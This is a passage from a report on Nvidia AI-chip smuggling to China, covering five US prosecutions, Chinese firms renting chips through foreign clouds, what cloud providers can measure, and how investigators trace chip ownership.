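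The ALX case has probably produced a conviction. A Chinese national living in Southern California pleaded guilty to conspiracy in a Los Angeles federal court in January 2026 (Clough, 2026, *Calif. Resident Pleads Guilty To Shipping AI Chips To China*). In June, the court sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). Neither report names the defendant, but the court, the type of offence and the value of the chips all fit ALX. The charge that Geng and Yang originally faced carries up to 20 years.

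### Janford Realtor

Prosecutors say that Hon Ning "Mathew" Ho and a man named Li used their company, Janford Realtor of Tampa, Florida, as a front to buy chips and export them to China through Malaysia and Thailand between September 2023 and November 2025. Despite its name, the company never sold a house. Ho is a US citizen born in Hong Kong and Li is a Chinese national, so the company was partly Chinese-owned, but it had no Chinese parent company.

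Ho, Li and a third defendant, Jing Chen, allegedly first found customers in China who wanted Nvidia chips and then placed orders through Janford and another US company, according to Fortune (2025). One supplier was Brian Raymond, founder of Bitworks, a hardware distributor in Huntsville, Alabama. Tom's Hardware's *Four Americans charged with smuggling Nvidia GPUs and HPE supercomputers to China* reports that Bitworks acquired the equipment legally before selling it to Janford.

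Bitworks was therefore a buyer and a seller. Its sale to Janford was domestic, so the case against Raymond depends on what he knew about the plan to export the chips.

This case involved much less money than the others. Wire transfers from China came to $3.89 million, and Raymond's company received about $2 million from Janford (Maruccia 2025, *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*). The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* lists four exports, the first two involving 400 A100 chips. The charges also cover ten HPE supercomputers and 50 H200 chips.

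Fox 13's *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China* reports that Greg Kehoe, the US Attorney in Tampa, publicly asked why a realty company would be sending graphics processors to Malaysia and Thailand. Any supplier who read the customer's name could have asked the same question. Raymond allegedly already knew the answer. All four men were under indictment by November 2025.

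### Operation Gatekeeper

Alan Hao Hsu, an American citizen living near Houston, has admitted to the kind of false domestic sale that prosecutors have only alleged in other cases. He and his shell company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports on 10 October 2025, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. The Wire China, an online magazine, reconstructed the purchases from court documents.

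Hao Global agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100 and H200 chips for about $160 million from Lenovo, a computer maker with headquarters in Beijing and North Carolina. The first purchase, in October 2024, was 60 circuit boards for $10.8 million, each built to hold up to eight H100s. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance staff that the end user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. A courier took the boards from Lenovo's distribution centre in North Carolina to New York, then flew them to Singapore and on to Hong Kong.

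Since the declared user was American, Lenovo had no reason to apply for a licence. It told The Wire China that it had made "a standard U.S. domestic sale" to a customer that had falsified its identity and paperwork. The court documents do not suggest that Lenovo took part in the scheme. Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asks whether Lenovo should have checked its customer more carefully. He argues that even if Nvidia does everything right, it still depends on server builders' checks.

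For his next order, worth $55.6 million, Hsu named a Thai AI company as the end user. Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company, wired Hao Global $1.5 million for the order on 15 January 2025, and two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit. The Wire China linked Fortune Global to Shengda, a logistics company in Shenzhen, through an email address in its website registration and a supplier's regulatory filing. In February BIS agents stopped the first boards from this order in Atlanta.

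The network then turned to warehouses around New York. Prosecutors allege that Fanyue Gong used a group chat to direct workers there to cover Nvidia's labels with stickers bearing a meaningless brand name, "SANDKYAN". Gong is a Chinese national whose company provides IT services to internet cafés, supermarkets and karaoke businesses. The chips allegedly left for Canada described as "adapters" and probably went on to China. Investigators found five such shipments.

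The scheme ended after a tip in early May 2025 led agents to pallets of Nvidia chips in a New Jersey warehouse. They sent an undercover officer and quietly removed the chips. The smugglers thought thieves had taken them, and a person linked to Fortune Global offered the undercover officer a $1 million ransom. Benlin Yuan, a Canadian citizen who runs Asiacom Americas in Virginia, allegedly organised a team to inspect the chips first. The ransom went to a government-controlled bank account, and BIS detained the goods when the group came back with three trucks.

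Yuan's company is a subsidiary of Beijing Asiacom, a Chinese data centre firm whose clients include Alibaba and ByteDance. Of the US companies in the five cases, it is the only one known to have a Chinese corporate parent, but the allegation against Yuan concerns recovering chips, not buying them.

The government's $160 million figure covers what Hsu bought or tried to buy. He paid $53 million, and prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth of chips reached China, according to Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. The Dallas Express' *Houston man pleads guilty in $160M Nvidia AI chip smuggling ring* reports that more than $50 million in wire transfers from China funded the purchases. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison at a sentencing hearing scheduled for February 2026. Gong is charged with conspiracy to smuggle goods and Yuan with conspiracy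 to violate export control law, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025). Both have pleaded not guilty.

### The Super Micro case

Super Micro, which sold ALX its H100s, is also the seller in the largest of the five cases. Prosecutors in Manhattan filed the indictment under seal on 17 March 2026, and it became public two days later, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Nvidia about the case on 1 June (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

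The three defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a US citizen who co-founded Super Micro in 1993 and sat on its board; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a sales manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a Taiwanese contractor. Super Micro, which is listed on the Nasdaq, is not a defendant. It told the Associated Press that the alleged conduct broke its policies (*3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence*, 2026).

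Liaw and Chang allegedly directed executives of a company in Southeast Asia to order $2.5 billion worth of servers from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025. According to prosecutors, as summarised in Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer*, the servers went from the United States through Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan and then to China. At least $510 million worth allegedly ended up in China. Because Super Micro exported the servers itself, the scheme needed a foreign customer that looked genuine rather than a front company in the United States.

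The scheme also needed that customer to pass an inspection. According to the indictment, as reported in The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, Sun helped stage "dummy" servers in December 2025 and lied to a Commerce Department officer who had come to check on machines that were already in China. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* describes workers using hair dryers to loosen the serial number labels on real servers and moving the labels to empty shells. An officer who checked serial numbers against a list would have found a match.

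Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. His sentencing is due in September 2027. Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026) reports that Liaw pleaded not guilty in April. Chang is a fugitive. Liaw's trial was due to start in November 2026. Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, reports that the court postponed it to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed a grand jury subpoena to Super Micro.

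Tom's Hardware identifies the intermediary as a Thai company and the final customer as Alibaba, which denies receiving the servers. Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry said on 13 November that it was investigating Super Micro and complained of limited cooperation. Super Micro replied that it had been responsive. Warren criticized Nvidia, which still listed Super Micro as a partner, and asked whether the audit committee of Nvidia's board had reviewed the company's checks on its customers since the indictment.

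### Greg Lui and Earthmade Computer

Greg Lui owned Earthmade Computer in the City of Industry, a few miles from ALX's office in El Monte. Agents arrested him on 1 October 2026 on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China, according to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). An FBI official said the customer was the Chinese government. Earthmade was both buyer and seller. Prosecutors have not described any Chinese owner.

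Lui and others allegedly used ALX's method on a larger scale. In 2023 and 2024 they gave manufacturers documents that named end users in Malaysia and Singapore, then had freight forwarders in those countries send the servers on to China. Exports to Malaysia and Singapore did not require a licence, as the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) notes, so falsely naming either country as the destination was enough to avoid the licence requirement.

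The clearest evidence prosecutors have made public concerns 27 servers with H100 chips. Earthmade ordered about $7.6 million worth of hardware for them from an American manufacturer, and a packing list recorded the servers' shipment from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, one of Lui's alleged co-conspirators told a Malaysian government official by email that all 27 had gone to China.

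In 2024 Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies. The money came from the country named in the paperwork, unlike ALX's payments, which came from Hong Kong. But shipping companies would have had little use for that much computing power themselves.

Lui faces one count each of conspiracy to violate export controls, outbound smuggling and conspiracy to commit money laundering, and up to 50 years in prison, according to CBS News' *LA County man accused of smuggling $300 million of computer servers*. He has not yet been tried.

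### Warning signs, and who could have seen them

Prosecutors say the hardware in all five cases was bound for China. The table lists the destination stated in the paperwork. Apart from the guilty pleas, its contents are allegations.

| US company | Role | Owners | Goods | Declared destination | Source of payment | Latest reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions | Buyer and seller | Two Chinese nationals living in California | Tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips, including over 200 H100s | Singapore, Japan, Malaysia | Companies in Hong Kong and China | Probably one guilty plea, with a sentence of a year and a day |
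| Janford Realtor | Buyer and seller, supplied by Bitworks | A US citizen and a Chinese national | 400 A100s exported; charges also cover ten supercomputers and 50 H200s | Malaysia, Thailand | $3.89 million in wires from China | Four people indicted, November 2025 |
| Hao Global (Gatekeeper) | Buyer and seller | A US citizen | $160 million of H100s and H200s ordered, about $50 million delivered to China | United States, then Thailand | Two Chinese companies, through intermediaries | Hsu and Hao Global guilty; Gong and Yuan pleaded not guilty |
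| Super Micro (not charged) | Seller | Public shareholders | $2.5 billion of servers ordered, at least $510 million diverted | Southeast Asia | The Southeast Asian company, on paper | Sun guilty; Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang a fugitive |
| Earthmade Computer | Buyer and seller | Greg Lui | Over $300 million of servers with A100s and H100s | Malaysia, Singapore | $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies | Lui arrested, October 2026 |

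A seller that refused every customer with a Chinese parent company would have stopped none of these purchases. Individuals owned the buying companies, at least two of those owners were American citizens, and Hao Global's paperwork named an American end user. The cases therefore give little support to the idea that chips are smuggled out of the United States mainly through subsidiaries of Chinese corporations. Those subsidiaries have less need to smuggle because they can use the chips in the United States.

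The other warning signs vary in how useful they would have been. ALX is the clearest example of a company founded just after the rules, but that sign would also flag honest newcomers. A purchase that does not match the company's business is harder to explain innocently. Janford is the obvious example, and Gong's karaoke clients would have made his company an odd owner of data centre hardware. This sign would have been less useful for Earthmade, a computer company buying computers, or for Super Micro's customer, which presented itself as a genuine buyer of servers.

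Payment from a third party in China or Hong Kong appears in three of the cases and is probably the most telling sign, but the original seller may never see it. Lenovo received its deposit from its customer, Hao Global, and only Hao Global's bank could have noticed that the same sum had arrived from Hong Kong two days earlier. An exporter's bank is often better able to spot a front company than the distributor that supplies the exporter.

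Relabelling comes even later. Lenovo had been paid and the goods had left its warehouse by the time workers in New Jersey were putting SANDKYAN stickers on the boards. Carriers, customs officers or a conscientious warehouse worker might have caught the fake labels. In the Super Micro case, the label swap was meant to deceive the inspector.

### What five prosecutions say about frequency

The cases prove that smuggling happens and that the ordinary checks can fail. Hsu's plea alone establishes that a shell company used false paperwork to get millions of dollars' worth of chips from a major supplier and move them to China. The cases contradict the denials of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Warren's letter cites a Bloomberg interview in which he denied that chips were being diverted overseas. The interview took place on 20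 November 2025, the day the Justice Department announced the Janford arrests.

Nobody knows what share of smuggling schemes prosecutors find, so the number of cases doesn't show how common smuggling is. Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that Gatekeeper stood out because it ran through the United States, where law enforcement is more active than in Malaysia or Singapore, and asked how many similar schemes there were. Grunewald believes that "quite a lot of people" smuggle opportunistically, often through trading companies that also do legitimate business, but this is an informed impression rather than a measurement.

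Which schemes come to light depends partly on luck. Agents found the New Jersey warehouse through a tip. Two of the loads sent there came from a Massachusetts vendor rather than Hsu, so even this well-documented network extended beyond the defendants. Grunewald supports a bill that would pay whistleblowers for such tips. If it passed, the number of cases might rise even if smuggling did not.

Prosecutions also lag behind smuggling. Lui's alleged shipments date from 2023 and 2024, and his indictment came in autumn 2026. A run of new cases in 2026 may reflect the amount of smuggling two years earlier, or the number of investigators assigned to it. The Wire China describes a steady loss of staff at BIS since the start of 2025, which could lower the number of future cases even if smuggling grew.

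The dollar totals also depend on what they count. Gatekeeper's shrinks by about two thirds if it includes only chips that reached China, and Super Micro's falls from $2.5 billion to $510 million if it includes only servers that prosecutors say went there. Even then, the Super Micro case is larger than the other four combined. Because one case makes up most of the total, analysts can infer almost nothing about undetected schemes from the average.

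Heim and Nvidia disagree about how much such quantities matter. Gatekeeper involved about 7,000 chips, while leading AI companies train their models on hundreds of thousands, and Nvidia says that building data centres from smuggled parts makes no technical or economic sense. Heim accepts that schemes of this size could not supply the largest clusters, but thinks they may supply research institutes or military users who run simulations on smaller ones. Nvidia replies that China has enough domestic chips for its military. The $510 million in servers alleged in the Super Micro case is about ten times what Gatekeeper delivered, which weakens the argument that the quantities are too small to matter.

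Criminal records do not include lawful circumvention. A Chinese-owned company that rents out servers in Texas does not need to declare a false destination, and it will not appear in any indictment, however common the practice is.

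## Renting the chips: why end use is hard to track

The smugglers in the criminal cases needed false paperwork to get hardware into China, but a Chinese company that rents chips doesn't have to move any hardware. It logs in to a data centre in another country, copies its software and data onto the servers, runs the job and downloads the result. Export lawyers call this remote access, and the business that sells it is commonly known as cloud computing. By recent estimates, remote access provides a fifth or more of the AI computing power that Chinese companies use.

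An exporter has to name the company that will receive the chips, but if that company rents them out, its name is a poor guide to who is using them.

### The companies behind one server

In the simplest case, a cloud company buys servers, installs them in its own building and rents them to customers by the hour. Large rentals often involve more companies. The *owner* buys the servers. The *host* runs the data centre and supplies space, electricity, cooling and a network connection, often without logging in to the machines. The *tenant* leases the servers from the owner and may sublet them. The *user* runs the workload, meaning a computing job such as training a model.

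The company that owns a server, the one that hosts it, the one that leases it and the one that uses it can be in four different countries. Suppose an American company buys 100 servers and installs them in a Malaysian company's data centre. A Singaporean cloud firm leases all of them for three years and sublets them to an AI developer in Hangzhou. The export paperwork names the American company and an address in Malaysia. The host has a contract with the American owner, and the owner has one with the Singaporean tenant. Only the tenant has a contract with the Chinese developer.

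A real chain of this kind runs through Datasection, a Tokyo company that sold marketing and data analysis services before moving into AI. w.media's *Japan’s Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions* (2026) reports that nearly all of Datasection's AI revenue in the year to March 2026 came from one intermediary, NauNau Japan. Datasection describes the customer behind NauNau as one of the world's largest cloud companies but does not name it, citing confidentiality. The Financial Times identified the customer as Tencent, the Chinese owner of WeChat.

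| Role | Invented example | Datasection's chips near Osaka |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | American company | Datasection |
| Host | Malaysian data centre company | Datasection |
| Tenant | Singaporean cloud firm | NauNau Japan |
| User | AI developer in Hangzhou | Reportedly Tencent |

At Datasection's Sydney site, the host is also a separate company, the Australian property trust DigiCo, which owns the building that houses the servers.

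Invoices don't show who uses a chip any better than shipping addresses do. Customers with billing addresses in Singapore accounted for $10.1 billion of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter it reported in August 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia said that the goods were "almost always shipped elsewhere" and that US-based customers bought 99% of the controlled data centre products billed there. An American buyer can therefore be billed in Singapore for a chip delivered to a third country, all before anyone rents it out.

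### Why most rentals were lawful

Until November 2026, every step in the invented example could be lawful. In mid-2025 BIS enforced no licence requirement on the American company's shipment to Malaysia, and it had long advised that a cloud provider does not export anything by renting out a server. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), the EAR still did not directly regulate cloud access in July 2026. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told the podcast ChinaTalk that regulations on remote access "didn't exist at all" before the November rule.

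The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to give BIS clear authority over cloud access, but the Senate did not pass it. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* reports that Nvidia set its own limit, telling data centre clients to give Chinese companies no more than 49% of their capacity.

There were exceptions even then. The headquarters rule covered chips for a Chinese company's own overseas data centre, and no US provider could knowingly support work on weapons of mass destruction. BIS could also attach cloud restrictions to the licences it granted. It now maintains that the headquarters rule covered many rentals too.

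### What the provider can see

What a provider knows about a customer's work depends partly on what it rents out. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Governing Through the Cloud* by interviewing six commercial providers and reviewing the privacy policies of large and small ones.

A customer who rents whole servers, an arrangement called "bare metal", installs all the software. The provider still controls the network and can measure electricity use, but it runs none of its own software on the servers, so it has difficulty measuring how hard the processors are working.

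A customer who rents a virtual machine gets what looks like a separate computer. The provider runs a hypervisor underneath it, a program that divides up the physical server and keeps customers apart. The hypervisor also lets the provider measure processor and memory use. Providers' terms generally bar them from looking at customers' code and data without permission, unless they need to do so to keep the service running or the law compels them.

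The third arrangement is access to a hosted model. The provider runs a trained model on its own chips, and the customer sends questions and gets answers through a programming interface. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reports that Chinese firms query advanced Western models on foreign platforms even when they cannot buy the hardware.

| | Whole machines | Virtual machines | Hosted model |
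|---|---|---|---|
| Who installs the software? | Customer | Provider installs the hypervisor, customer the rest | Provider |
| Can the provider measure chips, hours, power and network traffic? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can it measure processor and memory use? | With difficulty | Yes | Yes |
| Can it read the customer's material? | No | Not under normal terms | Questions and answers, if its terms allow |
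| Can the customer train a large model of its own on the chips? | Yes | Yes | No |

The hosted model gives the provider the most information but is the least useful of the three to a company that wants to build its own models. Companies that train large models generally want dedicated servers, either as whole machines or under a hypervisor.

### What bills, power and traffic reveal

Billing records are the most dependable evidence, because customers can't easily alter them. They show how many chips a customer rented, which type and for how long. The customer's "compute budget", an estimate of the most work it could have done, is the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed, the rental time and the share of peak speed that the chips usually reach.

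Heim and colleagues estimate that a training run of 10^26 operations would take around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% of peak speed, or 5.4 million chip-days. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report runs of that size. McGuire treats 200 of the most advanced Blackwell chips as equal to about 800 H100s. On that conversion, 8,000 Blackwells would need about 170 days for the same run. A provider that leased them out for three months could rule out such a run from its invoices alone. If the lease lasted a year, the provider could not tell from the invoices whether such a run took place, because the customer might have used the same hours for one large run, many small ones or answering users' questions.

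Other measurements help to separate these possibilities:

- **Traffic between servers.** Training a large model spreads one job over thousands of chips, which exchange data in regular patterns through fast connections.
- **Traffic with the outside world.** A training run needs little of it once the data has arrived, while a service that answers users sends and receives data constantly.
- **Processor use.** It stays fairly constant in training and usually varies when a model is serving users, as demand rises and falls.
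- **Job length.** Thousands of chips working together for weeks suggest training, particularly if the other signs agree.

In tests of such signals, classifiers trained on a public dataset from MIT reached 95% accuracy in telling AI workloads apart across ten model designs. Heim and colleagues warn that researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a narrow range of hardware. They add that even a 5% error rate could be too high if a false alarm meant reporting a customer to a regulator.

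Later work uses power draw to infer what chips are doing. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes an experiment in which a probe recorded the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Software then used the recordings to distinguish training, inference (running a trained model) and other computing with 97% accuracy. The probe does not depend on the chip's own reporting, which an operator could falsify. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) extends the idea to a whole data centre with a meter outside the chips, but it uses simulated power data because real measurements were lacking.

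Customers can try to disguise their work by deliberately running it inefficiently, but this makes large runs more expensive, and these already cost tens of millions of dollars. They can also divide the work among several providers, so that none sees the whole. Heim and colleagues think dividing it is impractical for the largest models, because a developer trying to stay below a well-chosen reporting threshold would need more than ten providers with enough chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is more cautious and recommends assuming that a cloud's many customers might all be working for one actor. It also rejects numerical precision as a reliable way to tell training from inference, since some developers train with the low-precision numbers usually associated with inference.

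None of these measurements identifies the purpose of a job. Training a model that recommends videos can draw the same power and produce the same network traffic as training one that selects military targets. A provider that has correctly detected training still has to find out who the customer is and what the model is for.

### What encryption and resale hide

Encryption hides the content of a customer's work from the cloud provider. Customers routinely encrypt the data they store or send. Newer chips, including the H100, also support "confidential computing", which protects code and data while the chip processes them, so even the server's operator cannot read them. The provider can still count the chips a customer uses and the hours they run, and measure the power they draw.

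The same technology could also make checks easier by letting a customer prove that it had run a particular safety test, or had not used a particular dataset, without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues thought this was promising in 2024, but nobody had yet fully tested it in commercial service.

Resale hides who uses the chips, even when the provider's customer records are accurate. A provider normally collects names, addresses, payment details and the internet addresses from which people log in. A determined customer can fake much of this, but a reseller does not need to. In the invented example, the American owner's customer really is a Singaporean company that pays its own bills. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers adopt the "enhanced due diligence" that banks use and look for the people who ultimately own a high-risk customer. This search would find the Singaporean firm's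 shareholders but not the developer in Hangzhou, who rents from the firm and owns none of it. RiCloud's proposed lease to a whisky importer raises the same difficulty, since the importer may not be the company that would use the servers.

To identify a subtenant, the owner needs a contract that requires the tenant to disclose its customers, and a way to check what it discloses. The tenant's login records might show where users connect from, when they are active and which language their devices use, but users can disguise their location by connecting through a server in another country.

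Sellers currently do most of their checking before the sale, comparing a customer's declared use with its actual business. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that export controls assume someone can also verify end use afterwards and keep restricted firms from getting equivalent computing power through the cloud, but provide no means of doing either.

### Why counting the chips does not identify the user

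BIS sends export control officers to data centres and warehouses to check that chips are at their declared locations. The visits can uncover smuggling, although the dummy servers in the Super Micro case were an attempt to fool one such officer. They are of little use against remote access, because renting a chip doesn't require moving it. An officer could match every serial number in a Malaysian data centre to the export records without learning whether the user was a Malaysian bank or ByteDance.

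Nvidia's visit to Megaspeed in October 2025 also did not establish who the company's clients were or what they were doing.

To identify the user, an inspector would need the leases, subleases, payments and login records, which companies in several countries would hold in a chain like the one above. The US government had eight officers worldwide in 2025, with one for all of Southeast Asia. It plans to have 20 by the end of 2026 and could have 65 a year later if Congress approves the money, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by Mint. More officers will make the counts more reliable, but they will learn about users only if they can also demand those records.

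### ByteDance: Oracle's American servers and a build-out in Malaysia

Anissa Gardizy of The Information, a technology news site, reported in 2024 that ByteDance was renting Nvidia's best chips from the American cloud company Oracle for use inside the United States, citing two people who knew of the arrangement. China Telecom, a state-owned carrier, had sought a similar deal with other providers. Alibaba and Tencent had talked to Nvidia about getting chips for data centres they would run themselves in the United States.

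According to Engadget, two small American providers refused to rent H100 servers to ByteDance and China Telecom because the requests "seemed to go against the spirit of U.S. chip restrictions". The refusals were voluntary, since renting out chips inside the United States doesn't require a licence.

American companies also rented servers to Chinese customers. Osawa and Holmes reported in The Information that Google and Microsoft offered Chinese firms Nvidia servers in data centres outside China (*Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips*).

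ByteDance's best-documented foreign project is the $2.5 billion Blackwell build-out with Aolani in Malaysia. When the plan became public in March 2026, Aolani had about $100 million of hardware, according to Reuters. ByteDance planned to use the chips for research outside China and to meet demand from global customers. Aolani told Reuters that it complied fully with the rules. According to a later Mint article, Aolani has about $2.5 billion of hardware and ByteDance is its major Chinese customer, so a good part of the plan seems to have gone ahead.

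An earlier report that ByteDance would spend $7 billion on access to Nvidia chips outside China is less certain because ByteDance denied it, as Tom's Hardware noted.

### Tencent and Datasection's two contracts

The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Tencent was using Datasection's chips through a third party. Datasection owns the Blackwell chips near Osaka and rents out their computing power (Benzinga, 2025).

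The deal consisted of two three-year contracts, according to figures from the Financial Times report, which the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC republished. One, worth $406 million, supported the purchase of 5,000 B200 chips for Osaka. The other, worth $800 million, was for the Sydney site, where Datasection planned to install tens of thousands of the newer B300s. People with knowledge of the Sydney project expected Tencent to be the main user. Writers often describe the two contracts as one $1.2 billion contract for a data centre in Japan, but only about a third of the money was for chips there.

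Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, told Barron's he would neither confirm nor deny that Tencent is the customer, according to Asianet Newsable. Nvidia responded that the export rules allow such clouds by design.

The arrangement quickly became Datasection's main business. The company was operating 20,180 AI processors by 18 May 2026, and it forecast that the same customer would bring in 79.9 billion yen over the following year, almost half its expected sales. A provider that depends so heavily on one customer has little commercial reason to ask it difficult questions.

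### Moonshot in Thailand, Europe and a Beijing filing

Moonshot AI, a Beijing developer, released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. That month the White House said the company had used Blackwell chips remotely through a facility in Thailand. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said Moonshot had most likely trained part of K3 there. Tom's Hardware reported in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* that the US government also said Moonshot had bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds.

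CNBC then reported that Moonshot had discussed renting clusters of 8,000 or more Blackwells in Europe. UA.News' *Moonshot AI sought access to Nvidia Blackwell chips in Europe* relays CNBC's account, which cites four people familiar with the talks. Two of them said the company wanted the chips for inference, and one also knew of an interest in training. CNBC did not report a signed contract. Moonshot, Nvidia and the US Commerce Department did not respond to its requests for comment.

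In November 2026, Bloomberg reported signed contracts for a much smaller number of chips, based on documents filed with regulators in Beijing, according to The Standard's *China's Moonshot AI rents Nvidia advanced chips in 432m yuan contracts*. In August Moonshot agreed to rent 32 Super Micro servers with B300 chips, valued at 432 million yuan. At the usual eight chips per server, that is 256 chips, far too few to train a leading model.

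The contracts valued each server at 13.5 million yuan, roughly 350% above the going rate in the United States. If the servers were outside China, the rental was probably lawful when Moonshot signed. If they were inside China, somebody had almost certainly smuggled them in, because BIS presumes it will refuse licenses to export Blackwell chips there. Smuggling would make the high price easier to explain, but the price alone doesn't prove it.

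At least one other smaller company has rented chips abroad, as Moonshot did. Aivres supplied 2,300 Blackwell chips to Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company, for a Chinese start-up. Indosat told reporters that the same rules apply to all its foreign customers, American or Chinese, as 3DTested reports.

Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models in Southeast Asian data centres run by non-Chinese companies. Techzine's *Chinese tech companies train AI models in foreign data centers*, which summarises another Financial Times report, dates the increase in overseas training to April 2025, when the United States restricted sales of the H20. DeepSeek was an exception because it had stockpiled Nvidia chips before the bans.

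### Cutting off access

Some analysts have argued that the United States is better off if Chinese companies rent chips than if they buy them. A company that buys an exported chip can use it for years, even if US policy changes, while a provider can close a rental account at once. Heim and colleagues rate closing accounts as highly feasible because providers already do it routinely. If Chinese companies came to depend on rented chips, the threat of cutting them off would give the United States leverage. Chris Miller, the historian who wrote *Chip War*, sets out this argument in a 2026 essay and notes that senior US officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, resisted tighter rules.

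According to Mint, some providers in Southeast Asia wrote clauses into their contracts with Chinese customers that let the providers end the service if US export controls changed.

The main objection is that a provider cannot take back a model the customer has already trained. Training produces a file of weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, which the customer can download and run on any suitable chips, including chips in China. Moonshot published the weights of K3, so other people can run it too. If Kratsios is right about Thailand, closing Moonshot's account there would not stop Moonshot or anyone else from running K3.

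The leverage is greater when a company uses rented chips to serve its customers, because it needs them every day. Moonshot, for example, paused new subscriptions in July 2026 to keep enough computing power for existing users, and most of the capacity CNBC's sources described was for inference. The House committee reports that the large Chinese technology firms, by contrast, train their most advanced models abroad and use domestic chips largely for lower-end inference. Cutting these firms off would delay their next models but leave much of their current service running.

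Miller complains that the Trump administration took few steps to turn this dependence into leverage, or to keep companies with military links out of the data centres. A threat to cut off particular companies also works only if the provider knows who they are. Datasection presumably knows who is behind NauNau Japan, since it cites a duty of confidentiality to that customer. But if a tenant sublets without telling the owner, the owner could obey an order to drop a named Chinese company and unknowingly keep supplying it.

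Industry officials told the Journal that a cut-off might also make it more profitable for smaller operators with only Chinese customers to hide from the US government and smuggle their chips to China, where US rules could not stop their use.

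## How investigators trace a chip from a US buyer to its user

Journalists and researchers piece together a chip's route from documents that companies and governments keep for other reasons, such as company registrations, customs entries, tenders and loan papers, because no public record tracks a chip from an American distributor to its user. Some start with an American buyer and follow its exports, while others start with a server in China and work backwards. They can seldom connect the evidence from the two ends, usually because a reseller in the middle publishes nothing.

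### Who owns the buyer

Company registries list a firm's directors and often its shareholders, and listed companies publish accounts that name their main subsidiaries. These records show who legally owned a company on a given date. They are less useful when a listed parent stops mentioning a subsidiary, as Inspur's listed company did with Aivres, or when the chain of owners ends in a shell company, as Megaspeed's does. Lawsuits sometimes provide the missing ownership information. According to International Business Times UK's *Two of NVIDIA's Top US Partners*, court filings describe Aivres as an indirect subsidiary of IEIT Systems, a company in the Inspur group.

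When ownership records don't link two companies, investigators look for other details that the companies share. The Wire China did this in July 2026 with Changkuai, a Beijing server company that Nvidia lists as a partner. The government registration number on Changkuai's website belongs to Hygon, a chip company that the US blacklisted in 2019. Changkuai's ten recent patent applications name the same three people as patents from Sugon, Hygon's largest shareholder, and from Nettrix, a server maker that former Sugon executives founded. Sugon and Nettrix are on the Entity List.

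Such matches vary in strength. In *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang*, a New York Times investigation, Zhao, Wee and colleagues found that the supplier of 28 Blackwell servers shared an email address with another technology company, which shared a phone number with two noodle shops and a dumpling restaurant. The shared number may mean only that one agent filed paperwork for all of them. The Wire China found at least 22 inventors' names in the patents of both an Inspur subsidiary and Rithmax, another Nvidia partner, an overlap that is much harder to explain by chance. But even a strong match shows only that the same people worked for both companies, not that one controls the other.

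### What Nvidia's partner list can show

Nvidia's website names almost 1,000 partner firms. Investigators can use the list to show quickly that Nvidia has some relationship with a company, as CBS News did for RiCloud and Aivres, but it doesn't prove that the company has received any chips. A spokesperson told The Wire China that companies are free to join the network and that joining "does not mean they receive products from us".

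Nvidia's partner list also changes without notice. Century Litong is a Chinese company co-founded by a business that Alice Huang's sister controlled. It gained a preferential status from Nvidia four months after its founding. Nvidia listed it as a partner until late November 2026, but Zhao and colleagues noticed that the entry was gone by 1 December. Investigators who want to cite the list need a dated copy.

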